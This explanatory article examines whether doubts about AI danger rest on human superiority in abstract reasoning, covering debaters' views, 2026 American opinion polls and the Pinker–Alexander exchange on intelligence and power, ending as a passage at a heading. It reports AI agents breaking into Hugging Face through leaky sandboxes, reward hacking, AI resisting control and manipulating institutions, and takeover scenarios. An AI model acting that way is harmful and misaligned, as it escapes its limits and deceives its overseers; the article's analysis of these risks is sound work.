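# Doubts that AI is a serious threat, and the claim that humans still reason better in the abstract

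## The two claims and the argument that joins them

In public debate, people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) is a serious threat often argue that humans still reason better than machines in the abstract. They mean that a person can find a general rule from a few examples and apply it to a case that looks quite different. To get from this claim to the conclusion that AI is not a serious threat, they must also assume that AI would have to match humans at abstract reasoning to do serious harm.

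The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, neither claim was new, yet a political scramble followed. Many sceptical replies also appeared, and several of them depended on how clever AI really is.

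### The systems and the dangers

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is software that learns by adjusting a huge set of numbers. Engineers train it first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and acts over many steps towards a goal. Researchers compare these systems with each other and with people on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

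Abstract reasoning has a fairly narrow meaning in this debate. For example, someone sees the letters abc turn into abd, works out that the last item moves up by one, and concludes that a row of one, two and three dots should become one, two and four. Knowing a lot about the alphabet helps little with the dots. A machine could store most of what people have written and still be poor at this kind of reasoning.

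"Serious threat" is the vaguer phrase of the two, because it covers four different dangers:

- Misuse by people: someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to break into a hospital's computers or to design a weapon.
- Accidents: a system does harm that nobody intended, through a mistake or through carrying out its instructions in a way nobody foresaw.
- Loss of human control: systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them.
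- Human extinction: everybody dies.

Any of the other three could in principle lead to extinction, but none of them has to. The political news site Talking Points Memo describes a middle case, in which a rogue system takes over the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out. That would be a loss of control and a catastrophe, but people would probably get the grid back.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay from 2025 that treats AI as a tool people can and should keep under control, sorts the risks differently, into accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It is a possible cause of loss of control and extinction, but a person can accept that misalignment happens all the time and still deny that it will ever kill everyone. So it helps to ask which danger a sceptic doubts.

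### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument that joins the two claims looks like this:

1. Today's AI lacks humanlike abstract reasoning.
2. It will go on lacking it for as long as matters.
3. A system without humanlike abstract reasoning cannot be a serious threat.

Therefore AI is not a serious threat.

People seldom state the whole argument. A September 2026 column on TechCentral.ie, *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, comes close. The columnist argues that language models cannot decide to wipe out humanity because they cannot reason and have no mind, memory or mental model of the world, but accepts that people might use AI to build terrible weapons. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a shorter version in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun called an AI takeover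 science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Because that claim covers only current AI, it leaves premise 2 open. LeCun addressed this gap with a separate point, that AI advances gradually in many fields and so no superhuman system can appear overnight.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. The remaining question is whether the premises are true, and checking them requires quite different kinds of evidence.

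Premise 1 needs support from tests in which people and machines face the same unfamiliar tasks under comparable conditions and the machines do worse. The tests must be recent, because "today's AI" refers to something new every few months. There must also be some reason to think they measure the right thing. A machine can reach right answers by a shortcut or give wrong ones because of the test's format, so performance (how often its answers are right) is only a clue to competence (whether it has the general ability the test is meant to measure).

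Premise 2 is a forecast, so a low score now supports it only weakly. It needs a trend, plus a reason to expect the trend to stop short of human ability. In April 2026, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, listed abstract reasoning that humans find easy among the things AI still struggled with. It then cited findings by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, that models can go from almost never succeeding at something to almost always succeeding in a few years. If abilities do surge like that, a large gap this year tells us little about the gap in three years. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related complaint to the psychologist Steven Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He grants that progress will level off one day, but sees no compelling argument that it will do so just below human level. The premise also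 needs a date for "as long as matters", because a forecast good enough to dismiss extinction by 2030 may be no use to someone thinking about 2060.

Few people argue for premise 3. To do so, they would have to establish what each danger requires of a machine, then give evidence that humanlike abstraction is among the requirements. Because the premise says "cannot", a single clear counterexample is enough to refute it for the danger in question. It also has to hold for all four dangers, and it's much more plausible for some than for others. Outwitting all of humanity for years probably does take a good deal of abstract reasoning, but helping a criminal write malware may not. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is itself doubtful about AI doom, points out that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". Self-awareness is not the same as abstract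 reasoning, but the same point applies to both. With accidents, a lack of abstract reasoning may even add to the danger. The Random Lengths News opinion piece *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) agrees that the machines are unintelligent and argues that the danger lies in recklessly using them for consequential decisions.

If one of the premises is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Premise 3 makes humanlike reasoning necessary for danger, not sufficient. A machine could reason as well as anyone and do no great harm because people never give it power, because they keep a good check on it, or because it has no harmful goals. Much scepticism about the threat does not depend on the reasoning gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, published in Scientific American in 2017, Michael Shermer,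 the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote that every doomsday story depends on a long series of ifs, any of which could fail. The arrival of human-level AI would settle one of those ifs and leave the others open. Someone who wants to show that AI is dangerous therefore has to make a positive case as well as defeat the joined argument.

### A worked example

An opinion article from September 2026 shows how the premises fare in ordinary use. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* is the work of a former physicist who helped to set up the University of Surrey's Institute of People-Centred Artificial Intelligence. He allows that the leading models are impressively good at writing, coding and mathematics. They still fail, he writes, at consistent reasoning, long-term planning, factual consistency and reliable performance outside the data they learned from. His case against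 an AI war on humanity then comes to roughly this:

1. Today's models fail at consistent reasoning and at unfamiliar tasks.
2. High costs, unsolved technical problems or a public backlash will probably keep them from becoming superintelligent any time soon.
3. A system short of superintelligence cannot defeat humanity, because people can cut off its electricity, cooling, chips or network.

So AI is unlikely to conquer humanity any time soon.

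His support for the second step is mainly economic. Training and running large models may prove too expensive for what they deliver, and a disaster could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of funding and research like those of the 1970s and early 1990s. Neither point shows that the reasoning gap is deep, since it might persist only because nobody pays to close it. In case somebody does, he also argues that a true superintelligence might understand that it depends on human industry and that wrecking that industry would be self-defeating. Here he no longer relies on the reasoning gap, since he attributes the machine's safety to its good reasoning.

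He denies the danger of extinction most firmly, though he calls it only "unlikely". He also mostly denies loss of control, but he thinks an advanced AI could gain some control by misleading people and manipulating institutions. He fully accepts the danger of misuse, and cyber disruption is one of the two hazards he wants dealt with first. The other, long-term economic upheaval, falls outside the four dangers. He accepts the danger of accidents because of the reasoning gap. He thinks people should worry most about "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives" with access to critical infrastructure, which may do harm because they lack the understanding to avoid it.

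That last view contradicts premise 3 in its general form. So does his own historical comparison, the WannaCry malware of 2017, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service with no capacity for abstract reasoning. He also illustrates the danger of incomplete intelligence with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth and everyone on it into paper clips, but he does not reconcile this extinction story with his assurance that extinction is unlikely.

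He calls disappointment the biggest harm. Executives see a good demonstration, mistake fluent language for reliable work, and lay off staff too early. The technology then fails to earn back its costs, and a disillusioned public abandons the parts that could have helped to cure cancer. Premise 1 supports this worry about misplaced trust well. The article as a whole supports "AI is unlikely to overthrow us soon" but not "AI is not a serious threat", and he doesn't claim otherwise.

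### Four combinations

Well-informed people defend all four combinations of views on whether humans still reason better in the abstract and whether AI is a serious threat. People who agree about the size of the reasoning gap still disagree about the danger, so the size of the gap doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

LeCun thinks AI is far from humanlike intelligence and poses little danger. He told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026 that language models are very limited and offer no viable path to humanlike intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) presents this as his reason for doubting that they could endanger humanity. Two weeks later Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he was not worried "at all" about extinction. He was equally calm about the hacking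 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. He blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test software. So he accepts that accidents happen and thinks competent engineers can prevent them. On misuse, he said in Seoul that developers can tune models not to give dangerous answers. According to 박, he also said there that current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is hard to square with his lack of concern, because cyberattacks are carried out with software.

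Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, sees both a large gap and real danger. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the claim that humans will be extinct by 2030 and denies that machines are superintelligent or trying to take over, but insists that there are "many real risks". Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that on 5 October Marcus warned that AI will cause deaths and that self-regulation is not enough to prevent them. Denying superintelligence is weaker than asserting premise 1, but his earlier criticism supports attributing that premise to him. Alexander recalls a 2022 dispute in which Marcus pointed out that the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two.

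Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI can learn to do whole jobs, so they have a commercial stake in their view. They expect AI to close the gap with humans. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they call agents that fully substitute for human labour inevitable. Seven weeks later, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they dismissed the best-known argument that AI will cause human extinction as untestable. They accept smaller risks that already have precedents, such as reward hacking, where a model finds a trick that scores well without doing the task. They even expect a period in which AI can resist human control in some circumstances, but trust people to correct the faults as they appear.

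They do not seem to expect the gap to close soon. In *You Better Mechanize* (2025), the blogger Zvi took them to believe that artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across the board, was relatively far off. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shift towards earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist podcaster, is a clearer example. In a debate that Shapira published as *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan expected AI to be improving itself within a year, thought it might already be smarter than any individual human, and put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

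Alexander and Geoffrey Hinton both see a closing gap and real danger, though for each man the evidence is stronger for one view than for the other. Alexander states explicitly in his letter that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. He wrote it to oppose Pinker's reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous, which shows where he stands, but his argument about ever-better models concerns capability and doesn't show that AI will do harm. For Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, the evidence is stronger on danger. Prospect reports that on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026 he called Hubinger's figure of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". His view of the gap has to be inferred from that remark, since such odds are hard to make sense of unless he expects machines to catch up.

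| | Small danger | Real danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gap** | Yann LeCun: language models are no path to humanlike intelligence, and extinction is no worry (Alliancy; Forlini) | Gary Marcus: no superintelligence yet and no extinction by 2030, but AI will cost lives (Marcus; Moriarty) |
| **Closing gap** | Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu: AI will replace all human labour, and the case for extinction has no evidence behind it (Barnett and colleagues; Barnett and colleagues) | Scott Alexander: AI will pass human intelligence, and Pinker's reassurances fail (Alexander). Geoffrey Hinton: an extinction risk above 10% is "not unreasonable" (Prospect) |

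The top row is weaker than it looks because neither man in it thinks the gap is permanent. Marcus writes that superintelligence will "presumably" come eventually. LeCun now runs a company, AMI Labs, and promotes a design that builds an internal model of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word. He sees this as a better route to machines that understand the world. So his version of premise 2 is a claim about language models, and he is trying to build machines that close the gap. If he succeeds, his confidence that AI is not a serious threat will have to rest on gradual progress and good engineering alone.

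## How many people doubt that AI is a serious threat

In polls from 2026, between a quarter and two-fifths of American adults said they were not worried about AI ending humanity. The share depends a good deal on the question's wording. Far fewer people doubted that someone will use AI to do harm.

### The polls on extinction

Three pollsters asked American adults about extinction in September and October 2026, and each offered a different set of answers.

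In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of respondents said they were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The sample was 1,202 people, of whom 2% had no opinion, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

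The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and asked how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The other 37% includes people who didn't know as well as those who saw a low risk or none, so not all of them were doubters. When the same poll asked about pausing AI development, 22% of all respondents didn't know, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. People who voted for neither must therefore have been unsure more often, and many of them were probably unsure about extinction too.

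Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of them saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. The other two-thirds includes everyone who chose a lower level of risk, even if it was just below "high".

News coverage of the Politico poll blurred the differences between levels of risk. The summary line of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure leaves out people who see a low risk, though they also think it could happen.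 More than 63% therefore accept the possibility, while far fewer expect it.

### How the question changes the answer

YouGov (2026) gives a cleaner count of the doubters because it reports unsure respondents separately. Between 31 March and 2 April, it asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 22% not very concerned and 16% not at all concerned, while 18% were not sure. In total, 45% were worried and 38% were not, compared with 73% and 25% in Quinnipiac's survey six months later.

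Part of the difference must come from the "not sure" option, which almost a fifth of YouGov's respondents chose and hardly any of Quinnipiac's did. It can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov's total would have reached only 63% even if everyone who was unsure had joined the worried side. The wording probably matters as well, since it is easier to worry that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of the human race. The two organisations also drew their samples differently, and there was half a year of AI news between the polls. These two polls alone don't show how much each factor contributed. The share of respondents who were not concerned at all varied less, at 16% in one survey and 11% in the other.

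Between 29 May and 3 June, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters on a stricter version of the question, and 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *NEW POLL*).

| Poll | What it asked about | Worried | Not worried | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 18% very, 27% somewhat | 22% not very, 16% not at all | 18% |
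| Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely | 73% gave any other answer | Included in the 73% |
| Politico (The Blaze), 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | 37% low risk, no risk or don't know | Included in the 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat | 14% not so, 11% not at all | 2% |
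| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH), 9–13 October 2026 | Risk of extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high | 67% gave any other answer | Included in the 67% |

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and tell Politico that the risk is low or moderate. She would probably not tell Ipsos that the risk is high, and she would not tell The Argument that extinction is likely. The same opinion would make her look worried in one poll and sceptical in others.

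The Quinnipiac and YouGov polls also set no deadline, so they count someone as worried even if that person finds Hubinger's ten years absurd and fears only for the next century. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) dealt with this in April 2023 by asking 2,444 US adults separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

Similar effects appear in the milder question of whether AI is good or bad for society. In the October poll for ABC and the Post, Ipsos found that 57% called it bad and 42% called it good, with almost nobody undecided. In the firm's four-day poll for Reuters, which ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact and only 11% said a positive one. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the other half of the 1,277 respondents were unsure or gave no answer. YouGov's spring survey, which offered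 "neither positive nor negative" as an answer, found 46% negative and 31% positive. The two Ipsos polls were only three weeks apart, too short a time for a change in opinion to explain the difference. Many people have only a weak view, and they report one when the pollster leaves them little alternative.

Even a firmly stated fear may have little effect on what someone does. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought that extinction was likely but still left AI off that list. They may not really believe it, or they may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to AP in October, brought up the film *Terminator*, said his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and added that he had no way to control any of it.

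### Doubts about misuse and loss of control

YouGov's spring survey also asked how concerned people were about fifteen other harms, with each respondent rating a random ten. The pollster, month and answer options were the same for every harm, so the results can be compared. While 38% were unconcerned about the end of the human race, 15% were unconcerned about AI being used to create harmful weapons, 13% about AI making crime easier, and 7% about misleading deepfakes (fabricated videos and recordings).

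The advocacy group Demand Progress found something similar in an older poll, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). It asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. Of these, 63% said yes, 17% said no, and 20% were unsure. The question gave biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples, which probably increased the share who said yes. But the figure for doubt about misuse is close to YouGov's, so the wording doesn't seem to have made such doubt look rarer than it did in YouGov's poll.

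The polls measure concern about loss of human control less directly. The closest item on YouGov's list was a decline of human oversight in decision-making, which only 10% were unconcerned about. That item covers a manager who lets software choose whom to hire as well as a system that nobody can switch off, so the result doesn't show that nine in ten people fear a rogue machine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is more direct. In its YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use models to harm others.

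When Quinnipiac asked people which of the two concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous agents. Only 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. The interviewers did not offer that answer, so the true share of complete sceptics is certainly higher.

The October Ipsos poll found the widest gap between dangers, with 73% seeing a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% seeing a high risk of extinction. At least 40% of the public therefore rate the hacking risk as high but not the extinction risk. "AI hacking" covers both criminals using AI tools and agents that break in unprompted, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, so the 73% can't be attributed to fear of misuse alone. Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction still expect it to do serious damage, which means they reject the conclusion of the joined argument.

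None of these questions isolates accidents.

### Who the doubters are

Doubters are more often Republicans than Democrats, though the size of the gap depends on who counts as a doubter. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including people who saw a significant or moderate risk raises the totals to 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters. Ipsos found that 24% of Republicans, 34% of independents and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports a wider gap on AI risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious.

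This gap seems to be new, and it opened because liberals became more worried rather than because conservatives became more sceptical. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives surveyed in 2023 were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

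The parties are still close together on AI by the standards of American politics. CBS News found in September that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the 2024 presidential candidates, would do better on AI regulation. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart, the smallest gap on any issue in the survey. The answers reflect loyalty to a candidate as well as opinion about AI, so they are weak evidence of who doubts the danger.

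The evidence on age conflicts. Ipsos found that 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and AP also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. But in YouGov's spring survey, 44% of adults under 30 and 44% of those over 65 expected AI to affect society badly. When the same respondents picked words for their feelings about AI, 39% of the youngest group and 53% of the oldest chose "concerned", while 22% of the youngest and 5% of the oldest chose "excited". Young adults may have soured on AI over the summer, or the different wordings may have led to different answers. These questions are about AI in general, and a young person may dislike it because of jobs or schoolwork, so the results don't show which age group most doubts that AI could cause human extinction.

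### Whether September 2026 changed minds

The autumn polls followed a few weeks of public warnings about AI and calls to restrain its development. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's endorsement of his warning drew wide coverage, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a post in favour of slowing AI development. The Blaze reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that it was time to pace it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and on 15 September he headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump from the opposite end of politics.

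Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and argued that America should lead the AI race. Later that month he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

If these events changed many minds, poll questions asked both before and after them should show a jump. The best comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos, which had been asking about AI's impact on society since March. The share of negative answers rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. But the poll has a margin of error of three points, so the rise could easily be chance.

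Quinnipiac's figures did not rise between mid-March and September. In mid-March, 55% of 1,397 adults said that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026). In September, 53% said so. Most of the growth in pessimism that Quinnipiac measured therefore happened well before Coxon resigned. However, a person could become more afraid of extinction without changing her mind about how AI will affect her daily life.

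AP's October poll with the research organisation NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63% in February. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Pew recorded 16% as not sure, whereas AP's three answers account for 99% of its respondents. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly. The polls therefore don't support a claim that alarm rose, and they differ too much to show that it fell.

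YouGov did conclude from its poll of 18 to 21 September that concerns were "rising quickly". But even a clear rise could have had any of several causes: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, the midterm elections were approaching, and campaigns against data centres were well under way. The increase among liberals in YouGov's figures could have happened at any time between 2023 and 2026. Trump's "hoax" remark may have prevented a similar increase among conservatives, but two polls three years apart aren't enough to establish that.

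The extinction figures from Politico and Quinnipiac can't show whether the warnings changed opinion, because both polls began after the warnings had spread. To measure that effect properly, a pollster would have to question the same people shortly before and after the warnings, or show the warnings to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves. None of the polls from these weeks did either, so they are good evidence of what Americans thought in the autumn of 2026 but poor evidence of why.

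### Whether doubts about AI's abilities go with less worry

If humans' better abstract reasoning is a reason to doubt that AI is a serious threat, people who think little of machine reasoning should worry less. None of these polls included a question about abstract reasoning, so they don't test this directly. The closest substitute is a question in YouGov's spring survey about how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. In response, 10% said it already was, 20% thought it very likely, 24% somewhat likely, and 27% not very likely or not likely at all, while 19% were not sure.

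YouGov breaks its results down by categories such as party, age and income, but not by people's answers to other questions. Even so, since 38% were unconcerned about the end of the human race and only 27% thought AI unlikely to overtake people, at least 11% of the sample were unconcerned without holding that doubt. These people, more than a quarter of the unconcerned, must have had some other reason or no particular reason.

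While 45% were concerned about the end of the human race, only 10% thought AI was already more intelligent than people. So at least three-quarters of those concerned did not think it was. A sceptic who points out what AI can't do today is telling most of them something they already accept. To reassure them, he would have to show that AI will stay that limited or that it doesn't matter whether it does, which are premises 2 and 3 of the argument.

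Many Americans seem to expect slow progress on particular tasks. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in a decade. For judging court cases, 57% rated it worse than professionals now and 52% expected it to be worse in ten years. For complex ethical decisions the figures were 58% and 56%, and for scientific research 39% and 33%. These are small improvements for a decade, and they seem inconsistent with the 54% who thought that AI already was, or probably would become, more intelligent than people. Some respondents may have expected that to happen much later, or may not have thought that judging cases well depends on intelligence.

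Two other surveys are consistent with the idea that people who think AI is less capable worry about it less. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, found that people who knew more about AI's capabilities recognised its risks more readily. Other explanations fit both results about as well. People who dislike AI may expect the worst of it on every question, and people who follow the news closely will hear about both its abilities and its dangers.

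## Whether a more intelligent machine would seek or gain power

Some reasons to doubt that AI is a serious threat would still apply even if machines reasoned as well as people. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on a mistaken idea of intelligence. If he is right, machines could beat people at every reasoning test without coming any closer to taking over.

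In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on the question. Pinker refused to take part in a "spectator sport", as Shapira notes in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, and instead wrote Alexander an open letter in the magazine Quillette. Alexander replied with his own open letter on 6 October.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Pinker thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. On that view it makes little sense to ask whether a machine is smarter than a person, just as nobody can say whether a submarine is better than a bicycle without knowing where the traveller wants to go. He complains that people who expect doom instead treat intelligence as "a quantity of power", which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, then to clever ones, and finally to a machine that knows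 everything.

Alexander's main evidence against this is that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, will probably also be good at spotting the next shape in a sequence. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number for each person, the general factor or g, which they calculate to account for as much of the variation in people's scores as possible. IQ tests are an attempt to measure it. Alexander points out that Pinker himself has written in support of g in humans.

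He then cites studies that found a similar factor in rats, primates and birds, and others that compare species with one another. Chimpanzees really are smarter than mice, he writes, and the difference may be due to little more than the number of neurons. Richard Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, suggested to Pinker that the long fight over human g had primed people to imagine a single scale of intelligence that covers animals, humans and machines. A factor within one species, such as the one IQ tests measure in humans, is poor evidence for such a scale, because members of a species have much the same kind of brain. A factor across species is better evidence, though animals share an evolutionary history that no language model has.

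For AI, Alexander relies on Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who by his account found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. If a model's score on a benchmark is λg + e, with the score and g in standard units, where g is the model's general level, λ is how closely the benchmark follows g, and e is whatever is left over, then the general factor explains a share λ² of the variance between models on that benchmark. If that share is 80% on two benchmarks and the leftovers are uncorrelated, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, so a model's result on one is a good guide to its result on the other.

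Alexander applies the 80% figure to "any benchmark", which is probably too strong. Such a figure is normally an average over the benchmarks the researchers chose, and some of those can correlate much less strongly with the general factor than others.

A large common factor also doesn't have to mean a single underlying ability. Among children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary, height and running speed rise together, and one factor would explain much of the variation in all three, but that factor is mostly age. Language models differ enormously in size and in how much text they trained on, and the bigger ones do better at nearly everything. Alexander more or less accepts this reading, since he thinks a model's intelligence is a function of its size and training data. This is enough for his argument, because he can expect most abilities to improve as long as developers keep scaling up their models,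 whether or not those abilities are really the same one.

This factor comes from comparing models with each other, so it doesn't show whether they will pass humans. Putting people on the same scale would require giving them the same tests and finding the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Alexander agrees that the patterns differ for now, with machines ahead at some things and behind at others, but he expects machines to pass humans eventually, even at the things they are relatively bad at, as they keep improving. The 80% doesn't establish that they will, because an ability with a small λ would rise only slowly as g rose, and an ability that no benchmark measures might not rise at all.

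Alexander also replies by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In Alexander's retelling, the argument is that every object is big in some ways and small in others. A snake may be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall, so it is naive to call anything simply "bigger" than a person. The conclusion is false, since a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person.

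The parody is a good reply to the view that having many dimensions makes a comparison meaningless. A cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger however one weights those measurements. A machine that beat people at every mental task would be more intelligent in the same unqualified way. But the parody gives no reason to expect such a machine, and Pinker's claim that every intelligent system is bad at some problems is some reason to doubt there will be one. Today's machines are more like the snake, because whether they count as more intelligent than people depends on which measurements someone cares about.

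The claim that humans still reason better in the abstract gives sceptics less support than they might hope. A system far better than people at breaking into computers and persuading strangers might be dangerous even if it were weak at other things. Its overall intelligence would matter much less than whether it had the abilities needed to cause a particular harm. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane makes the related complaint that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments that people should be having.

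### From intelligence to power

Pinker also argues that intelligence can't replace knowledge of the world, which a system can get only through observation and experiment. In 1846, for example, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet must be pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated. In 1859 he tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, but that one does not exist. He was just as intelligent the second time, and it took further observation to show which of his planets was real.

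Even a machine that reasoned perfectly would often have to wait for evidence. This is a good objection to stories in which a superintelligence invents a whole technology overnight by thought alone. How much the waiting would slow a machine down depends on the work. A biologist may wait days for cells to grow, while an agent trying to break into a computer can make many attempts in an hour and see at once which ones succeed. Mathematics may need no observations. Alexander writes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is evidence of growing ability, but it doesn't answer the objection.

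Nor would a dangerous machine have to know everything. It would have to know more than its opponents about whatever they were fighting over.

A more intelligent machine would still need some way to turn intelligence and knowledge into power. In a 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, Nick Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for humans' power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us. He gave the example of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay in Notes from the Circus, objects that this gives listeners a picture of helplessness without identifying the capacities that would put people in the gorilla's position.

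Intelligence alone does not seem to guarantee power. A lone, unarmed human who meets a gorilla in a forest has no power over it. Humans gained power over gorillas through tools, language and knowledge that millions of people accumulated over many generations. Machines might find equivalents in money, computing power and the cooperation of many copies of themselves, but people control most of those things at the start and can decide how much to hand over. The comparison with gorillas makes it plausible that a gap in intelligence could become a gap in power, but a forecast would also have to describe how that would happen.

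### Whether a machine would want power

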